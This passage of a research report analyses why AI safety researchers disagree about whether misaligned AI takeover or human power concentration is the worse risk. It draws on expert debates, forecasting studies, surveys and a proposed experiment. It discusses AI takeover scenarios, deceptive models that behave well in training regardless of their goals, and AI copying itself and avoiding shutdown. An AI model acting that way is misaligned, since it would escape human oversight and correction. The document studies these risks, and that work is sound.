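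Most of Davidson's remaining doubts concern future training. Companies are running out of internet text, so they may train AI mainly on automated tasks, such as writing software that a program then tests. This could give AI a drive to make progress every minute, use resources well and finish on schedule. If such a system took over, it might spend much of the future on things of no value to anybody. Davidson still expects some kindness to survive, especially in AI that works as a counsellor or teacher. He suggests that companies could train an AI software engineer in a simulated firm with colleagues and customers, and sometimes score how it treats them.

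### Objections to Davidson

Some readers doubted that the kindness of today's models is good evidence about an AI that takes over. Like Hubinger, they worried that a clever enough system would behave well in training regardless of its goals. Another reader replied that if a model plays a kind character in every relevant situation, it has become kind. But the relevant situation here is one in which the model controls the world, and nobody can observe its behavior there beforehand.

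One commenter agreed with Davidson if alignment is easy, but not if it is hard. Difficulty affects both how likely an AI is to take over and what it would do afterwards. Most AI takeovers would happen when alignment is hard, which makes L_M larger than it might seem. Suppose easy and hard alignment are equally likely. If it is easy, the chance of an AI takeover is 10% and a takeover loses 40% of the future's value. If it is hard, the figures are 80% and 95%. The expected loss given a takeover is then 89%, compared with about 68% for a simple average of the two losses.

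Another commenter, however, argued that extra alignment work makes a difference only where alignment would otherwise have narrowly failed, and that an AI that developers almost aligned probably has some human values. So when deciding where the next researcher should go, the loss that researcher could prevent may be smaller than the average loss from an AI takeover.

The longest dispute was about extinction. One reader argued that almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, but an AI with unpredictable goals could easily cause it. Another answered that no human has ever had enough power to test this, since even Hitler needed supporters, and a ruler who could replace everyone with AI would not. The first reader replied that most human desires are about other people, including the desire to make them cower, and that a terrible regime might eventually end, while extinction is permanent.

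### Sorting facts from values

Most premises in this debate are factual, meaning people with quite different values could in principle agree on whether they are true.

| Premise | Fact or value |
|---|---|
| Today's models are kinder and more honest than most people | Fact |
| Training rewards decency more reliably than evolution did | Fact |
| AI that seizes power has much worse goals than AI that doesn't | Fact |
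| People who seize power tend to be cruel | Fact |
| Rulers become less cruel once their power is secure | Fact |
| Future training will reward productivity more than kindness | Fact |
| An AI takeover would kill everyone | Fact |
| A universe full of efficient but pointless projects is worth almost nothing | Value |
| Permanent cruelty to some people is worse than extinction | Value |

Several of the factual premises use words like "decency" and "cruel", which assume a moral standard. Davidson acknowledges that his standard is largely liberal and Western. But he and his critics mostly seem to share it, and they disagree about which kind of ruler would meet it.

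A factual premise may still take a long time to settle. Historians can study how rulers behaved once they had no serious rivals, although all of those rulers still needed human workers and soldiers. Researchers can compare how generous models and people are in simulated dilemmas, but the models have nothing to gain or lose in those experiments.

### Whether slightly wrong values lose nearly everything

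Yudkowsky has argued that if the values steering the future are even slightly wrong, people could lose everything they care about. Carlsmith has examined a general version of this idea, which he calls "value fragility". It holds that if two agents want slightly different things, a future that one of them shapes with extreme effort will be worth little to the other.

Suppose a good future needs equal parts freedom and comfort, and its value is the square root of their product. There are 100 units of resources to divide.

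| Who divides the resources | Freedom | Comfort | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with the right values | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Someone who cares a bit too much about comfort | 40 | 60 | 49 |
| Someone who doesn't care about freedom | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Whether values are fragile depends on what kind of mistake the ruler makes. A ruler who gets the balance slightly wrong loses only 2% of the value, but leaving out an ingredient loses all of it.

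Which takeover would be worse may also depend on how intensely the ruler optimises for its values. An AI with a slightly distorted idea of honesty might act much like an honest one in ordinary situations, and differ greatly only when it could rebuild the world around that idea. Carlsmith considers it an open question whether a powerful AI would optimise that intensely. It might, for instance, get almost everything it wants from a small share of the available resources and have little use for the rest.

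Carlsmith notes that the argument from fragile values, which researchers usually give as a reason to fear misaligned AI, could also apply to differences between people. A dictator who doesn't care about freedom scores zero in the table, as an AI would. If values are fragile, either takeover could lose nearly everything, which puts L_M/L_H close to 1. If they are robust, a dictator and an AI that learned from human writing might both rule tolerably.

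So value fragility doesn't show which takeover would be worse. Somebody who prefers the dictator also has to believe that he is more likely than the AI to care about all the important ingredients of value, or that he would come to care about them after enough thought. Carlsmith treats this as a separate question, because people who start with different values might converge as they reflect, even if small differences in their final values would matter enormously.

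### What an AI civilisation would be worth

In comments on an essay by Matthew Barnett, Greenblatt predicts that thoughtful humans who reflect for a long time will move towards his own broadly utilitarian views, and that AI systems will do so much less. He thinks current training methods would leave AI with messy and oddly specific goals. Even an AI that tried to create good experiences might, by his standards, produce less than a hundredth as much value from the same computing power.

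Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, is less worried about what AI would do. He argues from total utilitarianism, the view that the best future is the one with the most well-being, whoever enjoys it. On this view, it isn't obvious that humans would use the universe better than AI. Few people are utilitarians, and most spend their money on themselves and their families. AI systems trained on human writing would share many of our moral concepts and might be conscious. Barnett sees no great moral difference between an AI that enjoys making paperclips and a person who enjoys owning a luxury watch. He concludes that alignment work is plausibly about neutral for a total utilitarian.

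Much of this disagreement is factual, because it concerns what people and AI would do with the universe. Greenblatt replies that most of the value would come from people who deliberately try to create good lives, rather than from the side effects of ordinary consumption. If people with 10% of the wealth wanted to use vast amounts of computing power for this, and everyone else wanted status, the status seekers might compete for land on Earth and sell distant computing power cheaply. The altruistic minority could then decide how to use most of the universe.

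This argument doesn't apply well to a human takeover, because it depends on there being many owners who can trade with one another, and a dictator who owned everything would have no need to sell. If 10% of people have the right motives, a randomly chosen dictator has a 10% chance of being one of them, and the chance is presumably lower for someone who seized power. Greenblatt's reasons for preferring continued human control to AI control are not reasons to prefer a human dictator to an AI.

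Greenblatt guessed that AI systems that took over would achieve 10–30% of the value that humans would. Barnett also gave numbers, in a ranking that included a long delay, though he said he hadn't thought much about the exact figures.

| | Built now | Built in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI | 100% | 50% |
| Unaligned AI | 15% | 25% |

Barnett and Greenblatt seem to have reached similar figures for different reasons. Barnett's figure for unaligned AI built now falls inside Greenblatt's range, and Greenblatt wondered whether they had only a minor disagreement about quantities. Greenblatt's figures depend on his prediction of how badly AI would use the universe's resources. Barnett puts great weight on the people, relationships and communities that exist today, most of which will be gone in a century. This would explain why alignment is worth 85 points now in his table and only 25 in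 100 years. Evidence that AI would create wonderful lives in distant galaxies should therefore change Greenblatt's estimate much more than Barnett's.

Neither estimate is based on much research. In the same discussion, Greenblatt said he had spent about a day on the question and guessed that people whose judgement he would trust had spent less than three years on it in total.

### Who guides the future

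Many people put misalignment first because they assume that misaligned AI would end human history. MacAskill rejects that assumption in a response to Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026). Hutchinson had noticed that longtermists, who think improving the very long-term future is a moral priority, were paying more attention to AI risks other than extinction.

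MacAskill thinks that if AI took control from humanity, the human species would survive in most cases, and the AI would settle other star systems in nearly all cases. On this view, AI safety is about who guides the future, since there will be a long future either way. He gives a less than 1% chance that something before 2100 prevents life from Earth from ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50% chance of an event that meaningfully changes the long-term value of that future.

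His argument for human survival is that an AI that had taken over could keep some people alive using a tiny share of its resources, since all of today's civilisation uses about one ten-trillionth of the resources in the solar system. It would be enough for a few AI systems to have some reason to do it, such as nostalgia, scientific curiosity or a promise to human allies.

Others in the discussion were less confident, and one thought extinction was the most likely result of humans losing control. Greenblatt thinks humanity could well survive a takeover, but warns that fighting between AI and existing governments might kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people.

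If MacAskill is right, AI takeover and human takeover are the same kind of disaster, because each gives control of the future to the wrong ruler. A researcher who put misalignment first to ensure that there was a future at all would lose that reason. She could still put it first if she thought an AI would be a worse ruler than a dictator. For a researcher who cares mainly about people alive today, the number of deaths matters far more than who settles the galaxy, so MacAskill's argument would help to change her mind only if it also gave her reason to think a bloodless takeover was more likely.

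### The same facts and opposite rankings

The easiest way to isolate values is to hold the facts fixed. Suppose Amira and Ben agree on exactly what would happen in each of two futures.

| | AI-run future | Dictator's future |
|---|---|---|
| During the takeover | A billion people die | Nobody dies |
| Life on Earth | People live comfortably and say what they like, but can't influence what the AI does | People live comfortably, but the police listen to everything they say |
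| Punishment | None | The ruler keeps a million opponents in lasting torment |
| The rest of the galaxy | Contented AI minds, doing things that people would find pointless | A thousandth as many human beings, all contented subjects |

Amira thinks the dictator's future is worse because she cares most about liberty and suffering. Ben thinks the AI-run future is worse because he cares most about people alive today and about humanity continuing. They also disagree about whether contented AI minds in the future count as much as contented humans. Amira thinks they do, which gives the AI-run future a huge advantage in her view. No experiment could settle this second disagreement, because they already agree on what the AI minds are like.

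Real people differ in these ways. A participant in *Discussion Thread* (2025), an online debate about which risks to prioritise, observed that most people have a strong drive to perpetuate humanity, and argued that effective altruists should concentrate on keeping the future free of suffering. JKM (2026) objects in *Longtermist EA's Hidden Human Bias* that longtermists have assumed that humans have a special status, against their own principle of impartiality. Barnett likewise thinks that favouring the human species for its own sake is a form of discrimination. Many people will still side with Ben, and they can do so without making a factual mistake.

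Suppose Amira thinks the AI-run future would lose 60% of the value of a good future and the dictator's would lose 90%, while Ben thinks the losses would be 90% and 45%. L_M/L_H is then 0.67 for her and 2 for him. If the model's other terms cancel out, she should put power concentration first and he should put misalignment first. Both rankings still depend on facts. If Amira learned that the dictator would release his prisoners, she might change her ranking without changing her values.

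Their ratios differ by a factor of three, which is small compared with the differences over likelihood in some earlier comparisons, such as the roughly 50-fold gap between Lifland's and Garfinkel's odds of an AI takeover. A general reason is that L_M/L_H must lie between 0.5 and 2 if each takeover would lose at least half the value of a good future and neither would be worse than having no future at all.

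The limit disappears for anyone who thinks one of the futures is worse than nothing. Someone who thinks lasting torment is far worse than an empty universe could put the loss from a human takeover at ten or a hundred times the loss from extinction. The limit also disappears if one takeover would be nearly harmless. For example, a total utilitarian who accepts Barnett's argument might think an AI takeover loses almost nothing, and see little reason to work on misalignment however likely it is.

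### Liberty and support for a pause

Some older evidence links moral values to researchers' opinions about AI. AE Studio's 2024 *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covers about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 members of the effective altruism community. AE Studio, a company interested in neglected approaches to alignment, recruited nearly all of the respondents through posts on two online forums.

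The researchers answered questions about their personality and their "moral foundations". Moral foundations theory holds that people's moral judgements come from a few distinct underlying concerns, which psychologists identify by looking for questionnaire answers that tend to go together. AE Studio used a version with three:

- *Traditionalism* values authority, loyalty and social stability.
- *Compassion* values care for the vulnerable and fairness.
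- *Liberty* values personal freedom, including the right to personal wealth, and resists government control.

Alignment researchers scored low on traditionalism and high on compassion, but they varied widely on liberty. On average, they valued liberty more and compassion less than the effective altruists did.

AE Studio then used a random forest to predict the researchers' opinions about AI from their psychological scores. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, each of which sorts people by a series of yes-or-no splits. One of the opinions was whether the researcher currently supported "pausing or dramatically slowing AI development", and more than 60% did. The predictions were significantly better than chance, and the liberty score was the most useful for making them.

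This is weaker evidence about values than it sounds. The model didn't include factual beliefs such as timelines or alignment difficulty, so the result only shows that liberty was a better predictor than other psychological traits. A high importance score also doesn't show whether people who value liberty are more or less likely to support a pause. Cameron Berg, who worked on the survey, wrote that liberty seems to mediate researchers' willingness to support one. Berg may be right, but showing this would require an analysis that also accounted for researchers' beliefs about the risk.

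Some readers suspected that most of the researchers surveyed were junior. AE Studio replied that about 80% had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for over a year. The survey is from 2024, when most of the researchers didn't expect AGI within five years, and their opinions may have changed considerably since.

Even a solid result about pausing wouldn't show which risk people put first, because a pause could give society more time to prevent both kinds of takeover. Opposition to a pause wouldn't show it either, since someone can oppose delay and still value alignment work. Barnett thinks alignment work is clearly valuable for people alive today, but that delaying AI would probably harm them, because they would miss out on greater wealth and longer lives, unless the risk of extinction or something similarly bad is at least one in three.

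Concern for liberty could also affect the two questions differently. A researcher who distrusts government control might oppose a pause that the state would have to enforce, and for the same reason fear a dictator with an obedient AI army most. Another researcher might value liberty just as much but think AI takeover is the most likely way for everyone to lose it, and so support the pause and put misalignment first.

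## How much of the disagreement these beliefs explain

The ranking formula can show which beliefs matter most when two researchers disagree. For example, two hypothetical researchers, A and B, are both 90% sure that capable AI will be agentic. A thinks such AI has a 50% chance of taking over (m), and that if it doesn't, a person or group has a 10% chance of doing so (h). B puts m at 5% and h at 20%. They agree that the two kinds of takeover would be equally bad, and that one more unit of work would remove the same share of either risk.

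| | Ratio | Puts first |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 8.2 | Misalignment |
| A with B's m | 0.47 | Power concentration |
| A with B's h | 4.1 | Misalignment |
| A, if work on power concentration is ten times as effective | 0.82 | Power concentration |
| Researcher B | 0.24 | Power concentration |
| B with A's m | 4.1 | Misalignment |
| B with A's h | 0.47 | Power concentration |
| B, if AI takeover is five times as bad | 1.2 | Misalignment |

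Swapping m alone reverses both rankings, while swapping h alone doesn't reverse either. The two ratios differ by a factor of about 35. Of this, m contributes a factor of 17 and h a factor of 2, so m accounts for about 80% of the gap on a log scale.

They share the same belief about agents, so it explains none of the gap between them. But it is still a crux for A, who would put power concentration first if she thought agentic AI was less than 18% likely and kept her other estimates.

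A would also switch if work on power concentration did ten times as much good at the margin. The low end of MacAskill's resource estimate implies that ratio if both risks respond equally well to effort. So two people could agree about how serious each risk is and still disagree about where the next recruit should work.

Values matter less for A and B than for someone like Davidson, who thinks AI takeover and human takeover are about equally likely. To switch priorities, B would have to think AI takeover is more than 4.2 times as bad as human takeover, and A would have to think human takeover is more than 8.2 times as bad as AI takeover. Neither will switch unless they consider one of the outcomes fairly mild or worse than nothing.

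These results depend on the invented figures, and another pair of researchers might disagree mainly about h. Finding out what divides real researchers requires asking them.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out what would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants spent eight weeks examining the risk from AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended some of them.

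Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with a member of the other group. On these calls they had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
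| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Date when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The groups hardly converged, and little of the small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI. Each group could list the other's best arguments fairly accurately, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement.

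*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters in a larger tournament in 2022 also did little to change each other's views, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments. People can be hard to persuade on other subjects too. When 29 scholars who had completed adversarial collaborations described them for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

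"Powerful AI" meant AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains of thought. Both groups expected it this century, so they disagreed mainly about what would happen afterwards. The sceptics' median date for AI becoming the main force was after 2400. Some sceptics thought AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, or that a "long tail" of tasks would still require humans.

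Rosenberg and colleagues identify four sources of the disagreement: how long AI will take to far surpass humans at everything, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it will be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Three of these resemble beliefs this report has covered about takeoff speed, alignment difficulty and the competence of institutions.

### How to score a crux

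Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. Participants then made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four more detailed questions.

For each question, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, and the chance of an existential catastrophe if it was. The researchers could then calculate the chance of catastrophe if the answer was no, because the average of the two cases, weighted by the chance of each answer, has to equal the participant's overall forecast.

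For example, Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe. She also thinks there is a 35% chance that evidence will emerge by 2030 that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she will raise her forecast of catastrophe to 28%. If it doesn't, she must lower her forecast to 15.7%, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%.

The question's *value of information* is how much the answer would change her forecast, on average. Moving from a forecast of p to a forecast of q counts as

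q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The score is the average of this quantity over the two answers, weighted by how likely Alice thinks each is. With logarithms to base 10, it comes to 0.0045. An oracle who told her for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe would score 0.217, so the question scores about 2% of that. This is typical of the better questions for the concerned group.

A question scores zero if its answer wouldn't change the participant's forecast. Six questions scored zero for the median participant in both groups, including two that people often argue about: whether US economic growth would average more than 4% a year until 2030, and whether the government would require companies to test AI models before releasing them.

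Another score, the *value of discrimination*, measures how much closer two people's views would be once they learned the answer to a question. One of the highest-scoring questions was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers calculated that, for the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or by about 5%.

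A yes answer would raise the median sceptic's forecast tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but the median concerned participant's forecast would still be 25%.

Factual beliefs may explain more than 5% of the disagreement, because that figure is for one question with an answer by 2030. Two people's disagreement could rest entirely on facts that nobody will know until 2060. Someone who forecasts 0.1% also can't expect to move far. Her possible future forecasts have to average 0.1%, so she can give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%. Nobody asked participants how they would respond to several surprises at once, so we can't just add up the effects of different questions.

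*The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* argues that forecasts on important questions usually come without the model of the world behind them. It credits this project with doing better than others, because the project listed cruxes and measured how much of the disagreement they explained. A full model would still be more useful than a list, since it would show how the cruxes relate to each other.

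### What the collaboration leaves open

The participants disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe. They did not have to say whether misalignment or power concentration should get more work, and their views on that can't be inferred from their answers.

The project's narrow definition of catastrophe further weakens the link between forecasts and priorities. It required human extinction, or a collapse that left fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy for at least a million years. A comfortable dictatorship wouldn't count. MacAskill, who expects humans to survive most AI takeovers, could consistently give such a catastrophe a low probability and still consider AI takeover a serious risk. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after moving some probability from catastrophe to an AI "takeover" that the definition excluded.

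The question about the next thousand years covered more outcomes, including very low human well-being, but it combined harm from misalignment with harm from misuse. The similar answers of 30% and 40% could therefore reflect opposite views about whether misalignment or misuse was more dangerous.

The sceptics' dates do suggest a reason to put power concentration first. If AI can do most mental work by 2100 but doesn't become the main force until 2450, people will control very capable AI for centuries, and someone may well abuse it in that time. A sceptic could accept this and still prefer to leave the problem to later generations.

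According to Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a journal version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. Most of the questions won't have answers until 2030, but the sceptics all came from the 2022 tournament, so its results give some evidence about their forecasting record. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

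Both groups in the tournament underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. Superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts in 2030, but AI reached that standard in 2025. This is a reason to doubt the sceptics' assumption that the world usually changes slowly. But it is weak evidence about catastrophe, and the tournament's experts were not the same people as the concerned participants of 2023. The sceptics also thought progress in mathematics hardly affected the risk. Their median forecast of catastrophe was 0.12% if AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030 and 0.10% if it didn't.

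The 22 forecasters had said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would affect them more than theory. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face may have been such a demonstration, so it would be worth asking them for new forecasts.

### How often people argue about values

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI into separate premises, including some the guests had only implied. They then compared optimists with pessimists and looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if an optimist and a pessimist settled all their others.

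| Type of root disagreement about existential risk | Share |
|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% |

The small remainder concerned definitions. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up, and whether people could recover from a catastrophic failure.

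These percentages count disagreements without measuring how much each one matters. A single disagreement about values could outweigh ten about causes. The guests may also have left out some of their real reasons.

A bigger problem is that almost everyone thinks extinction is bad, so a debate about whether AI will cause it involves little disagreement about values. When the guests discussed AI companions and human relationships, about a third of their disagreements were about what is good. Ranking an AI takeover against a dictatorship also requires people to compare how bad two outcomes are, so values should matter more than they do in the extinction debate. Koçak and colleagues did not study that choice, so the size of the difference is unknown.

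### Beliefs that change together

The swaps between A and B change one belief at a time, but changing one belief can be a reason to change others. If A became convinced that alignment was easy, for example, she should lower m and raise h. Lowering m to 5% and raising h to 20% would reduce her ratio from 8.2 to 0.24, the same as B's. The log calculation attributes only 80% of the gap to m, but in this case a single belief about alignment would explain all of it.

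Correlated beliefs also make surveys hard to interpret. Suppose a survey finds that researchers' priorities correlate at 0.6 with their views on alignment and at 0.5 with their timelines, and that the two beliefs correlate at 0.7 with each other. Alignment views alone account for 36% of the variance in priorities, and timelines alone account for 25%. Together they account for only 37%, because they mostly carry the same information.

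Timelines explain either 25% of the variance or 1%, depending on whether the analyst considers them before or after alignment views. The right figure depends on whether one belief leads to the other or both come from something else. Surveying more people would make the correlations more precise, but it wouldn't show which of these is true.

### Following one's peers

Other people are one such source. Of the questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative one for the median member of each group was whether others in that group would change their minds.

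| | Chance that peers change their minds | Median risk forecast if they do | Median risk forecast if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned, about respected alignment researchers | 20% | 6% | 32% |
| Sceptics, about superforecasters | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |

Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that participants treat their peers' opinions as evidence. If alignment researchers all became less worried by 2030, they would presumably have learned something reassuring. Participants might instead go along with people they respect, and the forecasts don't show which explanation is right.

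Even when deference is sensible, it makes a count of opinions harder to interpret. If 50 researchers hold a view because they trust the same five people, only about five independent judgments support it.

Researchers also choose their peers. Someone who already fears misaligned AI is more likely to apply to an alignment programme, so its graduates would share that fear even if the programme taught them nothing. If this self-selection explains the link between beliefs and priorities, moving a researcher to a different group would have little effect, whereas the move could change both their beliefs and their priority if people adopt their group's views after joining.

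### Trust in long arguments

The two groups also disagreed about how to reason. Concerned participants gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which sceptics doubted were much use for predicting the future. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* adds that sceptics tend to see the world as more resilient. These are still empirical beliefs in a broad sense, but an experiment on one AI model can't settle them.

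Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about what to make of the concerned group's trust in a long argument. One asked whether the group trusts long arguments in general or only this one, since trusting only this one might be special pleading. Another suggested that concerned people have to argue at length, because sceptics can point out that nothing like this has happened before, while anyone who expects a break with history has to explain why. A third accepted that explanation but thought it didn't help the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong even when there is a good reason for making them.

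The concerned participants might reject the premise. They said that many things would have to go right to avoid extinction, so in their view it is the optimist's argument that depends on many steps.

A general distrust of theory would probably lower m more than h, because there have been many coups but no AI takeovers. Suppose this distrust led A to cut m from 50% to 5% but only halve h to 5%. Her ratio would fall from 8.2 to 0.94, so she would narrowly put power concentration first. But nobody has seen a coup carried out by robot soldiers either, so a consistent sceptic might cut h just as much.

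People can also turn the same beliefs into different numbers. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. People could reasonably say 1/6 if asked how confident they are of rolling a star, counting only the side they are sure of, and 4/6 if asked whether a star could come up, counting every side that might have one.

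If two researchers treated their ignorance about AI takeover in these two ways, one would put m at 17% and the other at 67%. With g at 0.9 and h at 0.2, their ratios would be 0.88 and 7.5, so they would rank the risks differently without disagreeing about any fact.

### When values shape factual beliefs

*Motivated reasoning* means judging evidence partly by whether one likes the conclusion. A researcher who deeply distrusts the state might be too quick to believe that coups are likely, and one who has spent ten years on alignment might be reluctant to believe that it is easy.

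A commenter on the institute's summary thought AI safety researchers were especially at risk of motivated reasoning, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. The commenter argued that superforecasters would lose little by raising their estimate from 0.1% to 2%. But a forecaster with a reputation for calm judgment may also be reluctant to predict the end of the world. Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated reasoning as a possible influence, but their project did not measure it.

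If values shape beliefs, a survey can make values look irrelevant when it compares researchers who hold the same beliefs. Suppose 50 of 100 researchers value liberty highly, and 40 of them think human takeover is likely, compared with 10 of the other 50. Everyone who thinks human takeover is likely puts power concentration first, and everyone else puts misalignment first.

In this survey, the belief predicts the priority perfectly, so valuing liberty makes no difference among people who share the belief. An analyst might conclude from this that the disagreement is purely factual, even though researchers who value liberty are four times as likely to put power concentration first.

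This needn't be irrational. People who care about liberty may have read more about how democracies fail, and so know more about the risk. If so, showing the same history to people who care less about it should change their minds. But if people who value liberty believe in the danger because it fits their politics, contrary evidence may do little to change their minds. AE Studio's finding that liberty scores helped to predict support for a pause is compatible with both explanations, and with values affecting the choice directly.

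### A study that could separate these explanations

Researchers could find out more by combining a survey with experiments. They could first ask several hundred AI safety researchers where the next $10,000 should go, then ask for their estimates of g, m, h and the effect of extra work on each risk. To measure values separately, they could describe futures in complete detail, like the ones that divided Amira and Ben, and ask which is worse.

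They could then calculate each person's ratio and compare it with the answer about the $10,000. If most people's answers match their ratios, their beliefs and values at least fit their priorities. If somebody has a ratio of 8 but gives the money to work on power concentration, a factor outside the formula determined that choice. Half the participants should answer the question about money first and the other half last, since people who have just written down their estimates may feel obliged to be consistent with them.

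To test causation, a study would need to change participants' beliefs by randomly assigning the evidence they see. It could give half of them new, unpublished results on how well alignment methods work, and the other half new results on how well courts and auditors detect attempts to seize power. The groups would swap six months later. Participants would write down beforehand how each possible result would affect their estimates.

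If the alignment results change someone's m and their priority changes accordingly, that is good evidence that the belief was driving the priority. If m changes and the priority doesn't, the belief was probably not a crux, unless the change in m was too small to matter. If m doesn't change, the experiment provides little evidence about cruxes. Field's short readings mostly failed to change m, so the experiment would need to show participants much stronger evidence.

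The experiment also needs enough people. If 5% of researchers would change their priority anyway and good evidence raises this to 15%, it needs about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In total, that is nearly five times as many people as the Summit survey had.

The same experiment could test for motivated reasoning. Some participants would rate the quality of a study's methods before learning its result, and others after. If people who distrust governments rate the methods higher only after learning that the study found a high risk of coups, the conclusion is affecting how they judge the evidence.

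Training programmes could help measure the influence of peers. A programme with more suitable applicants than places could randomly assign some of those it accepts to mentors who work on misalignment and others to mentors who work on power concentration. Comparing applicants to different programmes before anyone starts would show how people sort themselves into groups. Comparing people with different mentors a year later would show how much they pick up from the group, because random assignment makes the two sets of people alike on average at the start.

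Participants should also judge some long arguments about events unrelated to AI that will be decided within a year. If those who trust the argument for AI takeover also trust these, they have a general way of reasoning, and the researchers can check how often it predicts events correctly. If they trust only the argument about AI, there is more reason to worry about special pleading.

People may still say one thing about priorities and do another, especially when changing their minds would mean changing jobs. The researchers could give every participant $100 at the start and again at the end to donate to a fund for work on one of the two risks. This would cost $56,000 for 280 participants and record decisions about real money as well as opinions.
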